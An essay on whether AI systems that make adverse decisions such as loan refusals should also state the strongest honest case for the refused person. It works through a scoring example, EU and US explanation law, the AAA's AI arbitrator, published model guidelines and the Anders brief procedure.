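# Should an AI that decides against someone also state the best case in their favour?

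## What people are told when an AI decides against them

An adverse decision refuses a person something or imposes a burden on them. Examples are a bank turning down a loan, an employer dropping a candidate before the interview, and an arbitrator finding for the other party. AI systems now make some of these decisions outright and draft others for a human to sign. The system may be a scoring formula with a few terms, or a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which reads a file and writes a conclusion. The decider is the AI system together with the organisation that uses it, and the affected person is the one the decision is about.

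People are usually given a short list of reasons afterwards, or nothing. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million. According to *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op* (Monterie, 2026), the company had used automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without telling the drivers enough about it.

Most of the law on the subject concerns how good the reasons for a refusal have to be. A separate question is whether the refusal should also include something on the affected person's side, such as the strongest honest argument that they should have won or a statement of what would have changed the result. A small case helps show how these differ.

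### One refusal, four kinds of content

Take a lender that scores applicants with this rule:

score = 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt + 2 × years in job

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and debt is a percentage of annual income. The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant earns €40,000 a year, has debts worth 30% of that and has been in the same job for 3 years. Her score is 16 − 15 + 6 = 7, so the lender refuses her.

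Here are four things the refusal letter could contain.

- A statement of reasons, which is an account of the main factors that led to the decision: "We refused your application mainly because your debts are high for your income."
- A counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision: "We would have approved you if your debts had been 24% of your income."
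- A best-case statement, which is the strongest honest argument, from the record, that the decision should have gone her way: "You have a steady job and owe less than four months' income, and a gap of three points is too small to outweigh that."
- Evidence for contesting, which is material she can use to check the decision and attack it: "We took your debt figure of 30% from a credit bureau's file, it cost you 15 points, and this is how to dispute it."

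The sentence of reasons leaves out how far she fell short. The counterfactual shows the gap, but only one way to close it (16 − 12 + 6 = 10). Another year and a half in the job would also have closed it (16 − 15 + 9 = 10), and the lender chose which way to mention.

The best-case statement argues that the decision should have gone the other way, while the other three describe how it was made or what went into it. Under a fixed rule, the argument can't change the result, because 7 is below the cut-off of 10 however strong the case. It can help only if it reaches an employee with the power to depart from the cut-off, or someone willing to ask whether the cut-off should apply to such a near miss. A language model that weighs a whole file doesn't apply a fixed cut-off, so the argument could in principle have changed its decision.

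### Recourse and contestation

A person who is refused a loan can seek recourse or contest the decision. Recourse means accepting that the decision was correct and taking steps to get a better one in future. Contestation means demanding that the lender revoke the decision because it was wrong.

The 24% figure can serve either purpose. If the applicant really does owe €12,000, her recourse is to pay off €2,400, which brings her debt down to 24% of income, and apply again. But suppose the credit bureau still lists a €2,400 loan that she repaid last year. Then her debt was 24% of income all along, her true score was 10, and the lender broke its own rule by refusing her. She doesn't need to change anything and has good grounds to complain, but she will only find this out if somebody tells her that the lender used 30% and where that number came from. If she were told only to reduce her debts,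 she would try to repay money she doesn't owe.

A person can also contest a decision based on correct inputs by arguing that the rule itself is bad. *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (PPC Land, 2026) describes a Finnish case in which a lender's system automatically rejected a man's loan application. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The explanation gave him no practical way to qualify for the loan, but it did give him very strong grounds to contest the decision. The case set off a wider debate in Finland about discrimination by algorithm.

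### What European data protection law requires

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bear directly on automated refusals. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but does not say what that covers.

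The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile telephone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that specialises in such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost.

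The company's explanation to CK was incomplete and contradicted the decision against her. It gave her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, but the profiling that the operator acted on had found her not creditworthy enough for a €10 monthly bill. CK then tried to have the Austrian ruling enforced. The City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, refused because it considered the company's explanation sufficient, although the company had told her nothing new since losing the case.

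The Vienna court that heard CK's next challenge appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert said this should include at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The court thought no one could verify the company's account with less, and it asked the EU court whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

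The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company had to give it in a concise and intelligible form, however complex its system was. Because of the word "actually", the company must explain the profiling that led to her rejection, including why it differed from the favourable score she received. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says the explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how.

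The Court did not adopt the expert's list. A company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, and doing so would not fulfil its duty, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise enough to count as an explanation. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

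This suggestion fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the judgment. The judges had just explained that the right is mainly meant to let people express their view on an automated decision and contest it, whereas a counterfactual on its own is better suited to recourse. In the loan case, the applicant learns from it that she should aim for 24%, but not whether the lender's 30% was true. The opening words of Article 15 fill this gap by separately entitling her to the data that the lender holds on her, though she may have to put the two answers together herself.

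The Court ruled that a company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the affected person may see. An Austrian law generally ruled out access wherever it would endanger a business secret, but the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that withholding the formula does not help consumers. Mathematical methods can simplify a complicated model enough for a layperson, or at least an expert acting for one, to follow it, but only if someone outside the company has the model. The objection overstates the ruling. The judges held that disclosing a formula is not enough, but they did not forbid it. Still, a company that wants to keep its formula secret can cite the judgment in its defence. The objection is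 also right for a simple rule such as the loan formula, which fits on one line and would be no clearer in paraphrase.

These rights apply to decisions made solely by automated means, so an organisation that gives a human real influence over the decision may fall outside them. The Court narrowed this exemption in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, when it held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that this ruling left open how much the person was entitled to know, a question the Court later answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

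### The Dutch regulator's draft guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has gone furthest in detailing what organisations should put in a decision letter. It published draft guidelines on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May (Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, 2026). At a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP announced that the final guidance would follow later in the year. The draft is not binding, but it shows how a regulator with a record of large fines interprets the law.

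The AP distinguishes between a general explanation, which an organisation must always have available (in a privacy statement, for instance), and a specific one, which it must give to anyone who asks about their own case. According to PPC Land, the specific explanation must contain the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm (such as the weights and intermediate steps), and the connection between the data and the outcome. The organisation normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the matter is complex.

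That would give the refused applicant nearly everything: her inputs (40, 30 and 3), the weights (0.4, 0.5 and 2), the working (16 − 15 + 6), and her total of 7 against a threshold of 10. This is much more than a bare counterfactual would tell her. It is also easy for the lender to provide, because the AP counts small linear models among what it calls "insightful" systems, whose steps a person can follow.

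Opaque models are at the other end of the AP's scale. Many factors interact in them, and no current technique recovers how inputs lead to outputs. The AP doubts that any method yet explains these models well enough for automated decisions about people, and it wants organisations to settle before deployment whether they will be able to explain their decisions. For the models in between, it discusses counterfactuals and measures of how much each factor contributed to the result. It considers neither sufficient, and cites a study that found no available technique complete enough to give the individual control over the decision. Organisations may therefore have to add context themselves. The AP does not count a language model's answer about why it made a decision as an explanation, because the model cannot inspect its own parameters or training.

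In the draft, the AP also draws on a 2024 ruling by an Amsterdam court to tell organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", and to replace internal variable names with a plain statement that, for example, the size of the requested loan weighed most. An organisation that withholds something to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system must say so, explain why, and tell the person how to complain and appeal. People also need to know about such rights to use them, and in an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know that they could ask for a human to step in.

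### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right to an explanation, which extends to decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not apply where other EU law, such as the GDPR, already provides the same right.

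On the face of the text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed much of the Act, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) accordingly gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the requirements on Annex III systems. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

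The right in Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the classification rules, which are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke the right before then. A refused applicant could reasonably reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the legislators postponed other provisions by name, but not Article 86.

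A second change, to Article 111, may matter more in the long run. Under the amended article, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in use before Chapter III's starting date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. But a private lender that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

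### Credit notices in the United States, and Colorado

American lenders have had to give reasons for far longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of her right to ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule advises against listing more than four reasons and does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the loan example, "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form, would be enough.

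The principal reason for a refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Under the commentary, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. Suppose that people who only just pass have, on average, an income of 40, debt of 22 and 2.5 years in the job, which scores 16 − 11 + 5. Compared with them, the applicant loses 4 points on debt and none on income. If the average for all applicants is an income of 50, debt of 28 and 4 years in the job, or 20 − 14 + 8, she loses 4 points on income and only 1 on debt against that average. An honest lender could therefore name either debt or income as the main reason for the same refusal.

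A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, comes closer to giving applicants evidence they can use to contest a refusal. When a lender uses a credit bureau's report in refusing an applicant, it must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she has the right to a free copy of the report and to dispute mistakes in it. An applicant whose file still shows a repaid loan as unpaid would need this information to find and dispute the error.

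Colorado tried to extend the approach beyond credit with its 2024 act on high-risk AI systems, Senate Bill 24-205, which covered lending, employment, housing, insurance, health care and other fields. When such a system contributed substantially to an adverse decision, the organisation would have to tell the affected person the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, and the type and sources of the data. The person could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature then postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 so that it could rework the act in its 2026 session. The 2024 text is good evidence of what legislators thought a refused person should receive, but it may not match what a Colorado company owes in late 2026, so anyone who has to comply needs the current statute.

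### Whether any of these rules requires an argument for the affected person

None of these laws requires a decider to say anything in favour of the person it has refused. The GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the American credit statutes and the Colorado act as passed in 2024 all require some form of reasons, and several also require evidence the person can use to contest the decision. In cases like CK's, the CJEU would accept a counterfactual as the explanation.

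The GDPR comes closest to requiring a case in the person's favour, because it gives her the right to express her point of view, but she has to build the case herself. Regulation B requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant only what counted against her, so the notice need not mention, for example, her three years of steady work. Article 86 of the EU AI Act leaves slightly more room. It requires an explanation of "the main elements of the decision", and a court might one day read that phrase to include whatever weighed in the person's favour. Even then, the organisation would only have to describe how it weighed the factors, not argue that it weighed them wrongly.

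These rules don't stop a lender from volunteering a statement of the best case for the applicant. In the EU, the lender would have to make sure the extra text didn't obscure the explanation, which the GDPR requires to be concise.

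## The case for having the decider state the best opposing case

The law allows a decider to state the best opposing case but does not require it, so the practice needs a justification. There are three arguments for it. First, a decider that has to write out the other side is less likely to miss something. Second, the affected person can see that the decider understood them. Third, the person gets a starting point for an appeal that they could not have drafted alone. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the other two, and each supports a slightly different kind of statement.

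### A best-case statement for the loan applicant

The applicant in the loan example scored 7 against a cut-off of 10. Suppose that she attached six years of bank statements to her application, and that they show €900 in rent leaving her account on time every month. Her credit file shows that she has owed about €12,000 for the past two years. The lender's formula has no term for rent, so none of those payments affected her score. The lender could write:

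> The strongest argument for approving your application is your record of paying rent. Your bank statements show 72 monthly payments of €900, none of them late, and for the last two years you made them with debts as high as they are now. Our score does not count rent, but it gives two points for each year in a job because we treat stability as a sign that someone will repay. Paying a fixed bill on time for six years is also a sign of that. If we gave you half a point for each of those years, your score would reach 10.

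Every claim in this paragraph is true, and a reviewer can check it against the file. "You have never missed a payment" would sound stronger, but the bank statements prove it only for rent. The paragraph is also specific. It cites "72 monthly payments of €900" instead of saying "You are responsible with money", which could go into anybody's letter. It uses only what is in the record, so it does not speculate that she will get a pay rise next year.

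It also relies on the lender's own standard, which is whether she will repay. She may need the money to fix the car she drives to work, and that might move a reader, but it is weak evidence about repayment. The rent argument is that the formula measures her likelihood of repaying incompletely. The lender would have to concede half a point, a quarter of what it already gives for a year in a job.

A best-case statement doesn't have to be a winning argument, and the lender can print its reply underneath. That reply may be a good one. Many tenants pay on time, including some who later default on loans. If the lender gave everyone half a point per year of punctual rent, it might have to raise the cut-off to keep its losses steady, and the applicant could fail again.

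### Catching what the decider missed

Deciders sometimes go wrong by overlooking a fact, and a statement of reasons is bad at exposing this because it lists only the facts they relied on. "Your debts are high for your income" is a true account of the loan refusal even if nobody opened the bank statements. Writing the opposing case makes the decider search the file for facts in the applicant's favour. If it finds 72 rent payments that the draft decision does not mention, it has to either explain why they are not enough or change its mind.

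Stating the best opposing case only works if the decider does it before the decision is final. The order matters particularly for a language model, because it produces text one piece at a time and each piece depends on what came before. The applicant's case can still influence the decision if the model writes it first, but if the model has already written "refused", that conclusion can influence how it writes the case. Psychologists have found that asking people to consider the opposite of what they believe can reduce some of their biases, though this does not prove that stating the opposing case makes an AI system more accurate.

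Even a lender with a fixed formula can learn from a large number of these statements. If rent is often the best argument for applicants who narrowly fail, the lender has a reason to test whether rent predicts repayment and to change the formula if it does. Applicants don't need to see the statements for any of this, so the accuracy argument requires only an internal memo.

### Showing the person that the decider understood them

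An applicant whose refusal letter contains one sentence about her debts can't tell whether the lender considered anything else she sent. If the letter cites her rent payments and explains why they might have been enough, she knows that the lender considered her case and refused her anyway. Unlike the accuracy argument, this one applies just as well when the refusal was correct, as a competent lender's refusals usually are.

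Stating the opposing case shows the applicant that she was understood only if she recognises the case as her own. Suppose she explained in her application that she has only three years in her job because she left the previous one to look after her father. If the letter discusses rent and leaves this out, she could feel that nobody listened, even if rent is the better argument. The decider may therefore need to acknowledge the point she cares about most as well as the point most likely to succeed.

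Automation weakens this argument somewhat. When a judge spends an afternoon setting out the losing side's case, the effort is a sign of attention. A language model can write a similar statement for every refused applicant in seconds, without any employee having read the file. The details still show that the system processed the applicant's documents, but a lender that let her believe a person had weighed them would be deceiving her. Studies of courts and workplaces have found that people accept bad outcomes more readily when they feel heard, but a machine-written paragraph may or may not make them feel heard.

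### A starting point for an appeal

In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh based a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. Roughly, this is a person's ability to represent their own interests to an institution, which they can't do well without knowing how it makes decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that Vredenburgh regards the ability to contest decisions as central to such self-advocacy.

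Vredenburgh argues for explanations. A best-case statement goes a step further, because people can know a rule without knowing how to argue against its result. Even if the applicant received the whole formula, as the Dutch regulator's draft guidance would require, she might not notice that the missing term for rent gives her an argument. Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error, although she usually has less information and expertise than the organisation. They also cite an objection that most explanations of algorithms require statistical literacy and knowledge of the field that laypeople can't be expected to have. The applicant would need neither to understand a plainly worded argument about her own rent.

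A best-case statement also requires only the file and the decider's standard, so a lender can produce one even when nobody understands the inner workings of its model. This helps answer another objection that Huang and Grote report, that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human institutions. There is still a different double standard, because nobody expects a human loan officer to draft an appeal for each applicant they turn down. A defender can rightly answer that drafting them would have taken the officer too long and that a language model removes most of that work, but someone still has to hear the appeals that follow.

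The rent argument gives the applicant grounds to contest the refusal, but a best-case statement would not help with the credit bureau's mistake about the loan she repaid. The AI draws the best case from the record, so the statement would repeat the mistake, and only the applicant knows that she repaid the loan.

She might mistake the lender's paragraph for her whole case, copy it into her appeal and leave out the one fact that would win it. The lender should therefore tell her that it wrote the paragraph from its own file, show her the figures it used, and ask what is missing or wrong.

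### Evaluative AI

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a related design in 2023, which he called evaluative AI. Decision-support systems usually recommend an option and explain the recommendation, and the human accepts or rejects it. Miller's system would instead give the evidence for and against each option the human considers, without recommending one.

A loan officer might consider approving a loan, refusing it, or lending half the amount. The system would show the applicant's rent payments and three years in the job as reasons to approve the loan, and debts equal to 30% of income as a reason not to. For the smaller loan, it would show that the monthly repayments are easier to afford but that the applicant's debts would still rise. The officer then decides without a recommendation to defer to.

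If the officer refuses, the evidence for approval needs little rewriting to become a best-case statement. But Miller designed evaluative AI to help the person making the decision, and the applicant sees the evidence only if the lender chooses to share it. Evaluative AI also needs an officer with time to weigh the evidence, and many lenders automate decisions to save that time. A lender can attach a best-case statement to a fully automated refusal, where there is no officer for evaluative AI to help.

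### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, people in a dispute agree to have a neutral person decide it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, now offers an "AI arbitrator" in which software does much of the analysis and drafting. This is the closest working practice to having a decider state the best case for the losing side, because the AI arbitrator writes out each side's case before anyone decides. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process.

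1. Each party submits a position statement containing its claims and arguments, together with its evidence and legal authority.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI writes a further set of summaries covering the case, the parties' positions and the key issues, with a timeline. The parties can comment on these, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.
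4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who edits them. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues the final version.

The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. Both must opt in; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA had trained the system on its past construction awards. Before the service expanded, the National Law Review reported that claims were limited to $25,000 and that insurance disputes were the next planned area. During 2026 the AAA extended the service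 to two-party, documents-only commercial cases.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator has little track record yet. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The AAA advertises decisions that come 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but it gave the same figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the service launched.

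Letting the parties check the summaries is a good way to show them that the decider understood their side, and it happens early enough to prevent some mistakes. But the AI arbitrator restates a party's case without strengthening it, and the parties check only whether the restatement is accurate. Suppose a subcontractor claims $18,000 for extra work and fails to notice that one of its own exhibits is an email in which the other side approved that work. An accurate summary could list the email among the exhibits but leave it out of the subcontractor's argument, because the subcontractor never relied on it. A best-case statement would build the argument around the email.

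The American Arbitration Association (AAA) comes closer to strengthening a party's case in a separate product, the Resolution Simulator. According to the law firm Dechert, the simulator is due in June 2026 and lets one party submit its documents and receive a simulated, non-binding decision. A monthly update in the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) also mentions work to help parties see "the strengths and gaps in their positions" at an early stage. This help is for people deciding whether to arbitrate or settle, and a party that loses does not get a statement of the best argument that it should have won.

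Such a statement might also help the arbitrator. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators could become reviewers of the machine's output, because people tend to accept automated conclusions even when these contain errors. The arbitrator currently receives the AI's analysis and a proposed award. Adding the best case for the losing party would give the arbitrator something definite to test the proposed award against.

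### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Many organisations will build their decision systems on a general-purpose language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave. These documents matter most when the organisation's own instructions don't mention the affected person's side.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document for its Claude models, distinguishes between Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, and other people, whose interests it should still take into account. A lender that uses Claude to process a batch of applications is a principal, but the applicants are not. An applicant who dealt with Claude directly through the lender's chat window would be a user, and therefore also a principal.

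Claude should be honest and considerate towards people who are not its principals, but it should not represent the other party's interests in a negotiation. The constitution also asks Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms their supporters would recognise, but that passage concerns contested questions of opinion, not decisions about individuals.

A loan refusal is not really a negotiation, since the lender is supposed to apply its criteria fairly. Even so, on the natural reading of the constitution, Claude would write the best case for the applicant if the lender asked for it, but probably wouldn't volunteer it. Under the constitution, businesses can restrict Claude's default behaviour, and Claude should follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. A lender could easily have such a reason for keeping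 its letters short.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is close to Vredenburgh's informed self-advocacy, provided that "people" includes the applicant as well as the lender's staff.

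The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule relevant to presenting the strongest case. The rule, which Mowshowitz covers in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, was about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the October 2026 edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. But the rule concerned opinions, such as those on tax policy, and an applicant's claim to a loan is not an opinion of that kind.

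None of these passages covers what a model should write to someone it has just refused. A model might infer from "care" and "agency" that it should state the best case in that person's favour, but the person couldn't count on it. An organisation that wants its refusals to include this statement should say so in the model's instructions.

### Does the statement give people false hope?

An applicant who reads a persuasive argument that she should have got the loan may well appeal, wait a month and lose, when she might have been better off applying to another lender straight away. The risk is greater with language models, which can make a weak case sound strong.

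The lender can reduce the risk by being clear about how strong the argument is. It can print its reply directly below the rent argument and tell her what an appeal can achieve. If it has the figures, it can add how often such appeals succeed: "Last year 50 people appealed by citing something our score leaves out, and we approved 4 of them." If nobody at the lender has the power to override the cut-off, the lender must tell her so in the letter.

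Stating the best opposing case can give people false hope, but leaving it out means some people with good arguments will assume they have none and give up. Which harm is greater depends mostly on what it costs to appeal. If a rejected loan applicant can ask for a free review by replying to an email, false hope does not hurt her much. If she would have to hire a lawyer, it could hurt her a lot, so the lender should word the argument more carefully. The risk of false hope is a good reason to give the odds along with the argument, but it doesn't justify hiding a good argument from someone who could use it.

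### Refusals with no respectable opposing case

Some people have no good argument, such as an applicant who sends the bank a forged payslip or one who applies for a job as a surgeon without a medical degree. A language model that must argue for them will do so anyway, and it may invent facts or excuses to do it.

A best-case statement has to be honest, so the decider must be free to report that it found nothing substantial. The Anders brief in American criminal procedure is similar. In it, an appointed lawyer who considers an appeal frivolous must still point to anything in the record that might support it. For the would-be surgeon, the statement might be one line: "The only argument we found is your ten years as a theatre nurse, and the law does not let us accept that in place of a degree."

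A lender could abuse this freedom by finding "nothing substantial" in every file. Requiring it to name the best argument it considered, as in the surgeon's letter, makes that harder, because a reviewer can compare that argument with the file. A regulator could also check how often the lender reports that there is no case, and ask for an explanation if it found none for any applicant who narrowly missed approval.

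In other cases there is an argument, but repeating it could hurt someone. Suppose a platform permanently bans a user for threatening a woman, and his best defence is that he was joking. She should not have to read a polished version of that defence, so the platform can send the statement only to him and whoever hears his appeal. The most honest argument for him may be about the penalty instead. If the platform's own rules set a 30-day suspension for a first offence, his best case is that a permanent ban is too long.

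## Legal rules that require stating the other side's case

Courts and public authorities must hear both sides before they decide, a principle lawyers call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, trace two reasons for it. Modern lawyers usually treat a hearing as a matter of fairness, because each party has a right to put their case. The classical principle was just as much about accuracy, since a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. Both reasons are also among the arguments for a best-case statement.

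To give a fair hearing, a judge must be open to persuasion, and her decision must take account of the evidence and address the parties' arguments. But she doesn't have to come up with arguments for them. If the loan applicant sent in her bank statements without mentioning rent, a lender that followed this principle would have to consider the statements, but it wouldn't have to work out that 72 on-time rent payments are a reason to approve her.

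A few legal rules require people either to write down a case they don't believe in or to reveal facts that hurt their own side.

### Anders v. California

The closest precedent for a best-case statement is the Anders brief. It is named after Charlie Anders, a man convicted of possessing marijuana in California in the 1950s. Anders couldn't pay for a lawyer, so the state appeal court appointed one. The lawyer studied the record, spoke to Anders, and told the court in a letter that the appeal had no merit and that he would not file a brief. Anders asked for another lawyer, but the court refused. He wrote his own brief and lost the appeal in January 1959.

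Six years later, Anders tried to reopen the case, arguing that he had been denied a lawyer for his appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him, 6–3, in *Anders v. California* (1967). The majority's main concern was equality. A defendant with money has someone to search the record and assemble arguments for him, whereas Anders got only his lawyer's conclusion.

Under the procedure the majority set out, an appointed lawyer who considers an appeal "wholly frivolous" may ask to withdraw, but must attach a brief identifying anything in the record that "might arguably support the appeal". The client receives a copy and has time to add his own points. The court then examines the whole record and decides for itself whether the appeal is frivolous. If it finds any arguable point, it must give the defendant a lawyer to argue the appeal.

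The justices expected this to help judges too, since references to the record and the law would make their own review more vigorous. Anders's case included an issue that could be overlooked when a lawyer sent only a bare letter. The trial judge and the prosecutor had both commented to the jury on his failure to testify. Anders didn't raise this in the brief he wrote himself, and the Supreme Court outlawed such comments in 1965.

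Justice Stewart, dissenting, replied that the point was not arguable in 1959 because the practice was well established. But somebody has to argue against a settled rule before a court can change it. The loan applicant's rent argument is likewise an objection to the formula itself, so a writer who looks only for breaches of the existing rule would miss it.

Stewart's main objection was that if the record contained an arguable issue, the appeal would not be frivolous and the lawyer would not have asked to withdraw. He thought the requirement made sense only on the "cynical assumption" that courts can't trust what appointed lawyers tell them. But an honest lawyer can wrongly conclude that an appeal is frivolous, and the brief gives the judges something to check that conclusion against.

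*Make Way for the ABA* (Duggan and Moeller, 2001) recounts the case of Steven Penson, who was sentenced to 18 to 28 years in prison in Ohio. In 1986 his lawyer wrongly certified that the trial record contained no errors requiring reversal. A week later, the appeal court let the lawyer withdraw without examining the record itself. When it later examined the record, it found several arguable claims and a plain error in the jury instructions on one count of assault. It still didn't appoint a new lawyer, and in 1988 the Supreme Court overturned its judgment.

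### Explaining why the argument fails

Wisconsin's version of the rule required the lawyer to list each point and explain why it lacked merit. Ellis McCoy was serving 12 years for abduction and sexual assault, and his lawyer refused to include that explanation. The lawyer's brief, which the U.S. Supreme Court called "schizophrenic" in *McCoy v. Court of Appeals of Wisconsin* (1988), made four arguments for overturning the conviction, then said that the appeal was frivolous and asked for permission to withdraw.

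McCoy's lawyer believed that explaining the weaknesses would mean arguging against his own client. Five justices disagreed, holding that explaining the conclusion harms the client no more than simply stating it, and that explaining it might lead the lawyer to law he had overlooked. Justice Brennan, one of three dissenters, thought that a lawyer who did this helped the court but hurt the client, with advocacy "so damning that the prosecutor never responds".

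Arkansas is stricter and requires the lawyer to list every ruling against the client and explain why none justifies a reversal. Weber (2002), in *Supreme Court of Arkansas Rule 4-3(j)*, quotes some of the resulting briefs. In a burglary appeal, the defence lawyer told the court that his client was the only person at the scene and had a white substance on his boots and coat consistent with the kicked-in plasterboard. The lawyer concluded that the evidence was sufficient to convict. In another appeal, the defence lawyer argued that the trial judge's rulings against the client were proper.

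Weber picked four briefs and calls them typical, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is. But they show that a person who has to both state a weak case and answer it may write little except the answer. A lender that prints its reply beneath the best-case statement runs the same risk. The lender doesn't have the ethical problem that troubled McCoy's lawyer, because it never represented the applicant.

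### Smith v. Robbins

California, by contrast, doesn't require a lawyer who finds nothing to argue on appeal to mention any point in the client's favour. Under a procedure its supreme court approved in 1979 in *People v. Wende*, the lawyer summarises the history of the case, with references to the record, and asks the court to look for arguable issues. The lawyer doesn't call the appeal frivolous or ask to withdraw.

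Lee Robbins, who had been convicted of murder, challenged this procedure in *Smith v. Robbins* (2000), and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. It held that states don't have to follow the Anders procedure and may use any method that reasonably ensures that the result of a poor defendant's appeal is related to its merit. The Constitution therefore no longer requires a statement of the best opposing case, even in criminal appeals, although many states kept the Anders brief.

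Souter's (2000) dissent in *Smith v. Robbins* explains what the brief adds. Under *Anders*, the lawyer first searches the record as the defendant's advocate, looking for any ground of attack. A neutral judge then checks whether the lawyer really acted as an advocate and whether he misjudged any issue. Souter argued that the judge's reading can't replace the lawyer's, because a detached reader does not search in the same way. He added that the prosecution won't expose a lawyer who didn't try, since "one does not berate an opponent for giving up".

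Thirteen retired California judges told the Court that, in practice, under the Wende procedure, a staff attorney at the appeal court usually wrote a memorandum on all the possible issues and presented it to the judges. The search for the defendant's best argument had therefore passed to someone who worked for the court. An AI that writes the best case for an applicant it is about to refuse is in much the same position, except that it works for the lender.

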